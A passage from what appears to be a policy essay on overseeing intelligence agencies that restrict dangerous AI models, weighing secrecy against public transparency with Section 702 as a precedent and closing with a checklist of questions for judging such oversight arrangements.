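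These are reasons to protect technical findings and to let overseers read logs inside secure rooms instead of taking copies away. They do not justify hiding the legal basis for a review, how many models officials restricted or how long each review took. De Mooy makes much the same distinction. Even the fact that officials restricted a model could sometimes be sensitive, since it shows that the model is dangerous. Officials could then delay announcing the restriction for a few months, as long as they told the intelligence committees at once.

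Section 702 is good evidence that an intelligence programme can stay useful despite some publicity. The government has published redacted court rulings about it for years, including some very embarrassing ones. Yet the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing still relies on information from it.

### Questions for judging an arrangement

- Who outside the agency learns that it holds a model, and must the agency tell them without waiting for a question?
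- Can the overseers test the same model and choose for themselves which log entries to read?
- Who can order the agency to stop, and how quickly?
- Who can dismiss the overseers, and would they keep their jobs if they accused the president?
- Can an employee report an abuse without going through the people responsible for it?
- Can the public find out the legal basis, the criteria and the number of models restricted?
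- When does the agency's authority expire, and does it have to stop using the model on that date?
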